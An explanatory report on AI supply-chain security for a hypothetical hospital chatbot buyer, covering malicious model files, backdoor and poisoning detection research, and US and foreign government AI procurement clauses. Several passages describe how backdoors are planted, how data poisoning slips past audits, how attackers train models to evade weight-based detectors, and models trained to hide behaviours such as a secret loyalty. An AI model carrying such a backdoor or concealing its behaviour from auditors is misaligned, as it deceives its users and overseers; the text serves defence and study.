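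The hospital should also first open the model on an isolated machine with no patient data, passwords or internet connection. The eight security agencies recommend this for data from outside, and it makes equal sense for models. Malware on that machine would find no patient data or passwords to steal and couldn't send anything out, though code that waits for a real hospital network might do nothing suspicious during the test.

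Malware scanners search model files for dangerous instructions. Many check for commands on a list of known bad ones, so an attacker can evade them by using a command that isn't on the list. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates this with a file that uses a less obvious Python library to write to a location of the attacker's choice. The scanner ModelScan missed the file because the library wasn't on its list. A second tool, which runs the file and watches what happens, missed it too, because it did not treat writing files as suspicious.

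Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and displays the most severe result. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the site labeled harmless models "Unsafe" if they contained a particular kind of custom layer. None of the scanners could read a format called Skops, so the site also labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" when "Not scanned" would have been more accurate.

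### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 model in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of malicious models but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the expected results of scanning a million models.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
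| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are real. At an hour per alert, one analyst would need more than five years to investigate them all. The absence of an alert is more useful because it lowers the chance that a model is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000.

The hospital can raise the share of alerts that are real by scanning where the risk is higher. If 1 in 100 models from unfamiliar accounts were malicious, about half the alerts on those models would be real. A second scanner would help about as much if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but scanners with similar lists tend to make the same mistakes.

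Measured error rates can be much higher than 1%. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a backdoor detector for LoRAs, small files that customise a larger model, in this case an image generator. The detector caught 96.55% of the backdoored files but also flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. If 1 file in 10,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one alert in a thousand would be correct.

When most alerts are false, people learn to ignore them. Of the 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 3,757 still appeared in public code. One of them, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 code repositories. The scanner may have found only that a file could run code, so a flag doesn't prove that anyone planted malicious code. Some developers may have looked into the warning and reasonably dismissed it, but it is more likely that most never saw it.

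### Searching for a backdoor

A malware scanner cannot detect a backdoor in a model's weights because the backdoor contains no code. A backdoor detector has to find odd behaviour when neither its trigger nor its form is known in advance.

IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, started the TrojAI programme on this problem in 2019. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compare two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare them with, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially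 as the models grew larger.

The programme also found that clean models can develop accidental triggers, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. A detector could therefore correctly find a trigger that nobody planted. The alert would still be useful, because an attacker might exploit the trigger, but it wouldn't show that the supplier had been attacked or was dishonest.

Microsoft released a newer kind of scanner in February 2026, which relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner prompts a model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, and the model often produces fragments of its poisoned training data. The scanner then tests pieces of that text as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of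 the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models. In a test this small, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Microsoft says the scanner has more difficulty when the response varies, as when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

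Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then give both models a different set of prompts. The clean model has never learned the hidden behaviour, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One test model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user enthusiastically praised Harry Potter, and prompts about Harry Potter were among those where the two models differed most.

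The method ranked relevant prompts far above chance for all eight backdoors in the main tests. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts similar to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That seems reasonable for a topic like Harry Potter but less so for a random string, which few prompts resemble. Microsoft's approach found only weak signs of memorised poisoned data when they tried it on one of their own backdoors, so the two methods may well detect backdoors in different models.

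Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for backdoor triggers in a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning tends to cause some of the same changes whatever the data, so Khilar compares these measurements with those from a few clean fine-tuned versions and looks for a token that stands out. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with a few hundred million parameters each.

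Khilar then acted as an attacker and trained eight models with a penalty for leaving the trace that the method looks for. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues' method did better against an attacker who knew how it worked, because the attacker couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But they tried only one kind of attack.

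Goldwasser and others proved that some backdoors escape detection, but Khilar points out that their proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights himself. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that someone who can only poison the training data is more constrained, because the model has to be able to learn the trigger during training, and an auditor could then reconstruct it. If Kaneko is right, a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor much better than an outsider who posts text on the web.

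A hospital that does find a backdoor should switch to another model, since Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved.

### Auditing the training data

The hospital can also inspect training data before anyone uses it, for instance if it pays a contractor to write fine-tuning examples. A simple audit can check for unusual word frequencies or use a language model to flag suspicious examples.

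In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned training data that such audits can't remove. They told one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while answering everyday questions briefly. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained other models on the rest. The remaining answers looked innocent, such as "Charlotte Bronte" for the author of *Jane Eyre*, but the other models still picked up the preference. In one set of tests with Ronald Reagan as the target, the attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 96% depending on the model, compared with zero after training on clean data.

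The team tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, a second model rewrote every answer. Another used a judge that was given the attack's exact method and target.

The attack requires a lot of control over the data. In most experiments every example was poisoned, and success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than their number. The attack would suit a dishonest contractor who writes the hospital's whole dataset, but not an outsider who controls only a few web pages. Making a model like a country is also fairly mild sabotage, though the team made versions in which the preference appeared only after a password.

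Scale makes it hard to protect the datasets behind large models. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. They assume that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor at any scale, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. For 250 documents to survive the filter, an attacker would have to publish about 250,000, which would make up only 0.00029% of the training text.

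A thousandfold increase in the attacker's work helps, but it may not be enough. At the price Alber and colleagues paid for fake medical articles, 250,000 documents would cost about $625, and the Pravda network has already published millions. A stricter filter would also discard more good text. If it removed 1% of the clean data, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

### The case for several layers

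Because each of these checks misses a lot, Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining them. They also want developers to secure their own systems. A developer would regularly compare the hash of its running model with that of the approved version, and require more than one person to approve each release. It would also keep training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and plant known bad samples to test whether its filters still work.

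These measures cover some of each other's gaps. Comparing hashes would reveal that someone had swapped the weights after training, but not that the training data had been poisoned. Model audits sometimes detected the poisoned data that Draganov and colleagues had got past every data filter, but they did worse when the model showed the planted preference only after a password.

The benefit of layering checks depends on how independently they fail. Two checks that each miss 10% of poisoned models would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. An attacker who knows about both can try to evade them, but must do so without breaking the backdoor. One of Khilar's evasion techniques destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, while another had no downside for the attacker.

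Adding layers can also burden developers. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a full record of each training step, but expect this to require more storage than developers have. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams, so that no single insider can work out how to get past every filter. They acknowledge that this would slow the teams down and might make the filters worse.

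Most of this work falls to developers. A buyer can add its own protection by using models from different developers to check each other's work, which Banerjee and Aarne also suggest. The hospital would have to pay for two models, and the second would offer less protection if both developers had trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### When the buyer has only online access

The model behind the hospital's chatbot stays on its developer's machines, so neither the hospital nor the chatbot's seller can scan its files or use the three detectors described above, which all need the weights. The hospital and seller also can't prove that the model answering today is the one they tested last month. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a particular model version.

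The hospital could ask the chatbot the same few hundred questions every week and look for changes in its answers. This might reveal that the developer had replaced the model without notice, but it would reveal a backdoor only if one of the questions happened to contain the trigger.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing a million a second would take about four years. But Microsoft found that in some models a single token from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. The hospital could test all 50,000 tokens one at a time with fairly little computation, provided the resulting behaviour was strange enough to notice.

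In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much an investigator can learn through conversation. They trained 56 models to have behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to them. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Many online services don't allow users to bypass the chat format in this way.

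The 35.5% figure is probably too optimistic for a backdoor with a secret trigger, because some of these behaviours appeared in ordinary answers. The extra tools helped much less on the models most strongly trained not to confess. Tools that examined the models' internal workings, which requires access to the weights, did worse than the best conversational tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a newer method found the hidden behaviour in all seven AuditBench models on which it was tried, after six others were excluded because they did not show their behaviour reliably enough. The method retrains part of the model, which can't be done through a chat window.

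Banerjee and Aarne consider conversational testing alone insufficient for national security, and a hospital shouldn't rely on it either. Government institutes test some leading models with more access than customers get, but a hospital can't order such a test. Instead, it can ask the chatbot's seller to find out from the developer which backdoor detectors it has run, on which version of the model, and how often it compares the running model with the approved one. The developer can easily give reassuring answers that the hospital can't verify, so the answers are worth much more if the contract makes the seller responsible for false ones.

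## Security terms in government AI contracts

A hospital is unlikely to persuade a large AI developer to accept liability for giving false answers about its model. The United States government has more leverage because it spends over $100 billion a year on information technology. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through, used this leverage to write a security clause for AI products. It published two drafts and a final text in under seven months, and suppliers won many of the changes between versions.

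### How a purchase imposes security

Suppose the hospital belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs and wants to buy its chatbot through a GSA contract. It starts by writing a requirement, for example that the chatbot can book appointments but can't open full patient records. Improving security probably costs least at this stage, because a seller can build a limit into the design more easily than it can add one later.

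Sellers then bid, and the hospital asks for evidence such as test results or a certificate. Federal buyers may judge bids only on factors they announced in advance, so a hospital that left security off the list can't easily mark a seller down for weak security. The contract's clauses make the winner's promises enforceable. While the contract runs, the hospital monitors the chatbot by running its own tests and reading the notices the seller must send. If something goes wrong, the hospital needs a remedy, such as suspending the chatbot, recovering money or ending the contract.

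A weakness at any step can make the others ineffective. A seller might promptly report that a new model follows malicious instructions more often, but the notice achieves nothing if it goes to a purchasing clerk who doesn't understand it. A hospital may have the right to end the contract but not risk doing so if it has no other way to book appointments.

### The White House memoranda

GSA's clause grew out of a series of memoranda from OMB, the White House budget office. In autumn 2024, OMB told agencies how to buy AI, building on an earlier memorandum, M-24-10, about managing AI that could affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced both with M-25-21, which covers agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22, which covers purchasing. M-25-22 tells agencies to prevent suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, avoid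 depending on one vendor, and "maximize" their use of American AI.

In July 2025 the president signed an executive order against buying AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas" (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). In December, OMB issued M-26-04, telling agencies to revise their purchasing policies to match. GSA aligned its own use of AI with all three current memoranda in an internal directive signed in March 2026 (GSA, 2026).

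The memoranda bind agencies, so a supplier has a duty only once an agency puts a term into a contract. The memoranda are also why GSA's clause covers political neutrality as well as security.

The White House was meanwhile loosening its demands on suppliers of ordinary software. They had been required to sign a government form attesting that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, OMB dropped that requirement in memorandum M-26-05, criticising it as burdensome, and left each agency to decide what assurance it needed.

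### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA released a draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, extended the comment period to 3 April after objections, and left the clause out of the contract update planned to include it. GSA released a much-revised draft on 17 June. It issued the final text at the end of September, effective 19 October, as a "class deviation", a departure from its published purchasing rules that it can adopt before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking, which has no date yet.

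| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems of any kind | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where incidental | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Data handling | No training on government data; staff see it only when strictly necessary | Automated controls keep staff from viewing it; no sale or unauthorised transfer | Hosting, support and security firms can have access as far as the work requires |
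| Model changes | 7 days' notice after finding a harmful change; 30 days' notice before planned ones | Same, plus immediate notice of emergency changes | 7-day notice kept; lighter duties where another company retires the model |
| Testing | Government can run its own tests at any time; supplier must provide the tools | Right kept | Right kept; supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools |
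| Subcontractors | Main contractor answers for everyone who supplies or runs the AI | Separate duties for four roles, or written attestations | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| National origin | American AI only, with no foreign components | Maximise use of models from US companies; low-risk foreign components allowed | Foreign-control terms need not pass to fully open models |
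| Penalties | Suspension until fixed; uncapped shutdown costs | Shutdown costs capped at a percentage left blank, after a chance to fix the problem | Suspension at any time; shutdown costs capped at 25% of the order |

Under all three versions, the government owns what its staff type into the model and what the model produces. The final clause also protects "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one foreign port could reveal a planned operation even if each question looked harmless. When a contract ends, the supplier must delete the government's data, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" (quoted in Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Deleting these matters because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model.

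The June draft's privacy controls could also make attacks harder to investigate. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists a requirement for audit logs that record processing without capturing the data itself. If someone hid malicious instructions in a referral letter, the supplier's log would show that the chatbot had read a letter but would not include the text, so investigators would have to get it from the hospital.

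#### Incidents and model changes

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, required a supplier to notify the buyer and the cyber security agency CISA within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident. The supplier then had to send daily updates and preserve its logs for at least 90 days. If these requirements conflicted with the procedures of FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, FedRAMP's procedures took priority. The June draft kept the 72-hour deadline and the daily updates, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The final clause gives the contractor 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, which would often include a breach that exposed government data.

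A 72-hour notification deadline gives a supplier enough time to find out roughly what happened, but attackers can act sooner. In October's attack on LiteLLM, the intruder was trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. A notice three days later would help agencies clean up, but it wouldn't stop the first thefts.

The clause is stricter than most commercial contracts about changes to a model. If a change materially weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers less accurate, the contractor must tell the government within seven days. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, so a contractor that rarely tests its model could go months without having to report anything. The drafts also required 30 days' notice before a contractor added a new company to the service, so that an agency could vet the company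 before any government data reached it.

Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November. A contractor who waited the full five business days would have told the agency on 7 October, leaving it 54 days to test a replacement.

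#### Testing rights

The government has the right to run automated tests on the product as its staff use it, and to keep the tests secret. Secrecy prevents the contractor from preparing for the questions, and testing the product in use may reveal a badly configured connector that a demonstration on a separate copy might hide. Even secret tests will probably miss a backdoor.

The final clause also gives the government a summary of an AI agent's recorded steps, showing, for example, which sources it consulted and which model handled each part of a task. A hospital could use such a summary to trace how a chatbot canceled the wrong appointment. Contractors have to provide only what their systems record. If a required feature doesn't exist when the contract begins, they can offer a temporary substitute while they make best efforts to build it.

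### What companies objected to

The March draft banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, the ban would have excluded nearly every leading model, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and people around the world contribute to libraries such as PyTorch. Critics objected to terms including the ban, the clause's broad scope and the unlimited licence it gave the government, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, argued that heavy terms could drive suppliers away and leave the government less secure.

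GSA conceded all three points in June. Agencies could use a model only for the work in the contract, whereas the March draft had allowed "any lawful Government purpose". The new origin test was based on who developed and ran the model, whether a foreign government could compel the company to disclose data, and whether foreign parts introduced security risks. This was much closer to the wording of M-25-22 and a better test of security, because a widely inspected library with foreign contributors may be safer than an American one that nobody has checked.

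The June draft kept one contentious term, which barred models from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. This was the central issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain their models, so the term mainly affected filters and usage rules outside the model. Some of those rules exist to prevent misuse, so the term might have removed some protection from the government systems it was meant to safeguard.

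The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence and the new approach to foreign ownership. But PSC (2026) still wanted GSA to phase in the clause and to revise obligations that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not meet.

Those obligations became the main dispute of the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on the June draft. Nvidia objected that the developer of an open-weight model might have no contact with the government or its data, and so could not accept duties for protecting that data. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it didn't control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing in part that the agency had no authority to make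 it.

Both companies' objections had merit, but if GSA had fully accepted both, nobody would have been responsible for the model. A platform company can't guarantee every answer another firm's model gives, but it chooses which models to offer, and it can verify signatures, scan files and block a model's access to tools it doesn't need. It would be reasonable to hold the company responsible for that choice and those precautions.

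GSA compromised by tying duties to the data, as Nvidia had proposed, so a subcontractor now falls under the clause only if it handles government data. The main contractor remains responsible overall but has to make only "best efforts" when vetting its subcontractors. It can show compliance through its subcontracts, written attestations from subcontractors and records of its own checks, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A contractor need not pass down the foreign-control terms for a "fully open" model, one whose weights, code and training data are all public. Models with only public weights get no such exception. The distinction makes some sense for security because outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering, but very few leading models would qualify.

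### What critics still say

The final clause dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" and requires reasonable efforts to make models answer factual questions accurately. "Hallelujah," Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said in an interview for *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects the shorter version to do much less harm, but he thinks an official could still use the accuracy requirement to put political pressure on a supplier.

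The clause also creates a security problem. A supplier that faces suspension "at any time" for reasons it can't predict may spend its effort on avoiding political trouble rather than on security, and a buyer with limited testing time has to divide it between checking for ideology and checking for leaks. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, sees many improvements but still expects parts of the clause to discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

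The clause protects the confidentiality of government data much better than it protects the model from tampering, which is a more basic gap from a supply-chain perspective. Although broad, the March draft did not require suppliers to sign model files, list training datasets or look for backdoors. GSA knew about the risk and asked in June for comments on whether the clause adequately dealt with foreign-controlled changes that could "covertly affect" a model's outputs or decisions.

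Tying duties to data handling probably widened this gap. Suppose the chatbot's seller runs LiteLLM on its own servers. The library's developer never handles the hospital's data, so it isn't a subcontractor under the clause, even though a malicious release could expose everything the chatbot reads. The same is true of a company that publishes a poisoned dataset. The seller remains responsible to the hospital for what happens, but the clause creates no duties for the people best placed to prevent it. GSA could close much of the gap without trying to bind volunteers by requiring the seller to wait before adopting new releases, check where components came from and keep an inventory of them.

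### Defence purchasing

Congress has asked the Pentagon to deal with tampering more directly. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, has two sections on AI security. Section 1512, which governs the department's own practice, required a department-wide policy on protecting AI systems within 180 days. It lists threats such as prompt injection, malicious code in saved model files, model extraction and supply chain attacks. It also calls for testing, monitoring and security throughout a system's life.

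Section 1513 requires the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and the theft of model weights. Requirements should be stricter where the risk is higher, and the most capable systems may need protection against the best-resourced attackers, in practice foreign intelligence services. The department must build on existing schemes, including its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and can then change its contract rules to make suppliers comply.

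| | GSA clause | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Government data | The AI system, including its weights and training data |
| Suppliers covered | Contractors, and subcontractors that handle government data | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department |
| Checks | Government tests, notices, attestations | To be set by the framework |
| In force | Since 19 October 2026 | Binds suppliers only once contract rules or contracts include it |

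Section 1513 set no deadline for finishing the framework, but it required a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026. Such reports need not be public, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the work has progressed. A defence supplier can't breach Section 1513 itself. Until the department writes the framework into its contracts, suppliers' duties come from older clauses designed for ordinary computer systems.

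The delay is partly justified. Protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service could require guarded buildings, vetted staff and machines cut off from the internet. Most commercial AI companies don't work this way, and if the Pentagon demanded such protection for every product, it might be left with a handful of suppliers and older models. But a framework could start with cheap measures, such as checking hashes and giving agents narrow permissions, while the department works out the expensive ones.

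### Britain, the European Union and Australia

The main AI purchasing documents elsewhere mostly let the buyer decide what to include. Britain published guidelines for buying AI in 2020 and an AI playbook for government staff in 2025. A procurement note, PPN 017, suggests questions that officials can ask about AI in bids. Much of the note concerns companies that use AI to write their bids, which has little to do with product security. These documents are guidance, so they bind a supplier only if its contract repeats them. Britain does have binding cyber security requirements for many central government contracts, but they weren't written for AI.

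The European Union has model contract clauses for AI that are closer to GSA's clause. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The full set is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and it follows the Act's requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and cyber security. A lighter set is for all other AI systems. A city buying a benefits system can attach the full set to its ordinary contract, which still has to settle matters such as price and liability. Using the clauses is voluntary, but they are binding once both sides sign them.

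Contract terms let a buyer require good practice before the law does, or for a system that the law treats as low-risk. A hospital's appointment chatbot, for example, might well fall outside the high-risk category, but the hospital could still ask for the full set of terms. A small hospital would have to persuade the seller to agree, however, and the seller could point out that no other customer had asked for them.

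Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses, which cover both suppliers that sell AI products and those that use AI to deliver a service. An agency can, for instance, require a consultancy to get approval before using AI on government work and to keep records of that use. These requirements would apply to a consultant who pasted confidential files into a public chatbot, which is a fairly common risk. By contrast, GSA's final clause deliberately excludes contractors' internal use of AI unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The Australian clauses are optional, but most Australian federal agencies must follow a separate policy on how they govern their own use of AI.

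GSA's clause binds suppliers more directly than any of the others, and contracting officers must include it when it applies. But it covers only purchases under GSA's rules, so the hospital could buy the same chatbot under its own department's contract and get none of these terms. The law firm Bradley (2026) sees the clause as a sign of where federal purchasing is heading, because M-25-22 directs every agency to adopt similar requirements.

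Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as data governance and supply chain security.

### Who can insist on these terms

GSA's revisions are decent evidence that the government's bargaining power over AI suppliers is limited. The largest buyer in the world's largest AI market asked for American-only components and uncapped shutdown costs but got neither. Some companies had warned that they might sell to agencies through other contracts. The government kept its right to test, its ban on training with its data and the seven-day notice, which were less of a burden on suppliers.

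AI companies want federal customers. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GSA negotiated a 40% discount for agencies using Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase. But a company can easily offer a discount, because it can end the discount later and still provide the same models to everyone. Security terms may require a different product, and agencies that haven't committed to a particular purchase are in a weak position to ask for one.

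Unlike a private buyer, GSA can also add a clause to thousands of existing contracts at once through a "mass modification", and it planned to include the AI clause in one scheduled for 6 November. In the spring, Bradley advised suppliers to negotiate during the 60 days they would have to respond, because a company that accepts without negotiating has probably lost its chance. Small suppliers are less likely than large ones to have lawyers who can review the clause in that time, so they may accept it and discover their new duties only after an incident.

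Private buyers can copy the wording of federal contracts, as Zava recommends, but they lack the government's bargaining power. A hospital group would do better to negotiate jointly with other buyers, or to buy from a seller that already offers the federal terms. Once a company has built the tools for side-by-side testing, giving other customers access should cost fairly little.

### Buyers who can't use their rights

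As Zava points out, an evaluation window is of little use to an agency without its own test suite, and the agency needs someone to write one. To compare two versions of the chatbot, the hospital would need a few hundred realistic requests, some containing hidden instructions, and someone able to judge the answers. Few hospitals can spare such a person, and it would be hard to find one within 15 days.

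GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including whether the agencies were prepared to share what they knew about buying AI. Sharing would help a great deal. For example, if GSA maintained one set of secret tests for medical chatbots, every federal hospital could use it at a small cost per hospital. But the tests would lose value if they leaked, so GSA would have to run them itself or trust many people to keep them secret.

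Inexperienced buyers can also ask for the wrong thing. A hospital might demand many security documents because they are easy to count, but not notice that the chatbot has permission to email anyone. A short requirement about what the product can access and whom it can contact would be easier to check and probably more useful.

### Whether earlier clauses changed suppliers' behaviour

American defence contracts provide the best test of security clauses. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. For years the Department of Defense mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general visited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use basic protections such as multifactor authentication and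 strong passwords.

The department later made contractors score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87% reported a score below 70. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells help with compliance and so had an interest in a bad result, but the contractors reported these low scores themselves.

Other contractors reported scores that were far too high. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104. Eighteen months later, a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

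That settlement relied on the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly makes false claims to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Whistleblowers can bring a case themselves and keep a share of the money. An engineer who knows that a federal attestation is false therefore has a reason to report it, which makes the attestation more reliable than the same statement to a private hospital. But the Act does little about honest mistakes. An AI supplier that attests that its model has no known backdoor will usually be telling the truth even if the model has one, because the supplier has no reliable way of finding it.

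The defence department eventually concluded that self-assessment wasn't enough. In November 2025 it began phasing in CMMC, which will require independent assessments for many contracts. This history suggests that contractors can fail to meet a compulsory, specific clause for years if nobody checks. The clause surely still led some contractors to buy better security, but measuring how many would require comparing them with similar firms outside defence.

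GSA's clause is in some ways better designed than the early defence one, because the government can test the product instead of relying on the supplier's account. For subcontractors, however, it still relies largely on attestation. The main contractor can collect signed statements from companies it can't inspect, and those companies may rely on statements from their own suppliers, so the product can contain a poisoned model even if everyone signed honestly.

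### Small suppliers

Passing security duties down the supply chain costs small companies the most relative to their revenue. The Pentagon estimated that an independent CMMC assessment would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years, before any spending on the security itself. That is about $35,000 a year, or 10% of defence revenue for a company that earns $350,000 a year from defence work and 0.1% for one that earns $35 million. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology firms, told GSA that the agency's June draft would burden these firms disproportionately and that they would need technical help to comply.

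Some small suppliers will leave the federal market, which could improve or weaken security. An agency could lose careful specialists as well as careless ones, and it may end up more dependent on the big companies that others already use. But a firm that can't afford to tell its customer about a breach within three days should perhaps not be handling medical records. The final clause spares small firms that never handle government data, and it requires contractors to provide guidance and documentation where security depends on how the customer sets up the model. A more generous version would have the main contractor test the security of its small suppliers' products and pay for the testing out of the contract price.

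The clause's financial penalties are also weak. If the hospital's chatbot order is worth $400,000 and the agency ends it for cause, the seller owes at most $100,000 towards the cost of shutting the system down. The seller may worry more about losing later sales. In *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026), a July notice on supply chain risk, GSA warns that if contractors can't reduce a risk, it can remove individual products from sale, refuse to extend contracts or terminate them.

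## Excluding AI suppliers on security grounds

GSA's power to remove a product from sale covers only its own contracts. A government can go further by excluding a supplier, which bars agencies from buying from it and may require contractors to remove its parts from their products. Security terms depend on suppliers largely complying with them, but a government that excludes a supplier has usually decided that the supplier, or a foreign state with power over it, might cause harm on purpose.

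### How an exclusion works

Section 3252, an American law from 2010, shows the usual steps for excluding a supplier. Congress feared that global supply chains had exposed the Pentagon to sabotage, so it let the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the requirements. The secretary must consult purchasing officials and obtain a risk assessment. He must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk of an adversary sabotaging or subverting such a system, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also explain the decision to Congress.

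Section 3252 doesn't require the government to warn a supplier or hear its side before excluding it, presumably because Congress had foreign adversaries in mind, which have no right to a hearing. The supplier can sue afterwards. The exclusion can extend to components, so a contractor that built a covered system around an excluded model has to replace the model.

Governments that exclude a supplier give customers very different amounts of time to switch. When the US Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in June 2024, customers had about 100 days before updates stopped. Britain gave its phone companies more than seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment. A hospital could probably connect its chatbot to a different model within days, but it would then have to test the new one. If the deadline is too short for testing, the hospital may end up using an untested model,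 but a longer deadline would prolong its exposure to the supposed danger.
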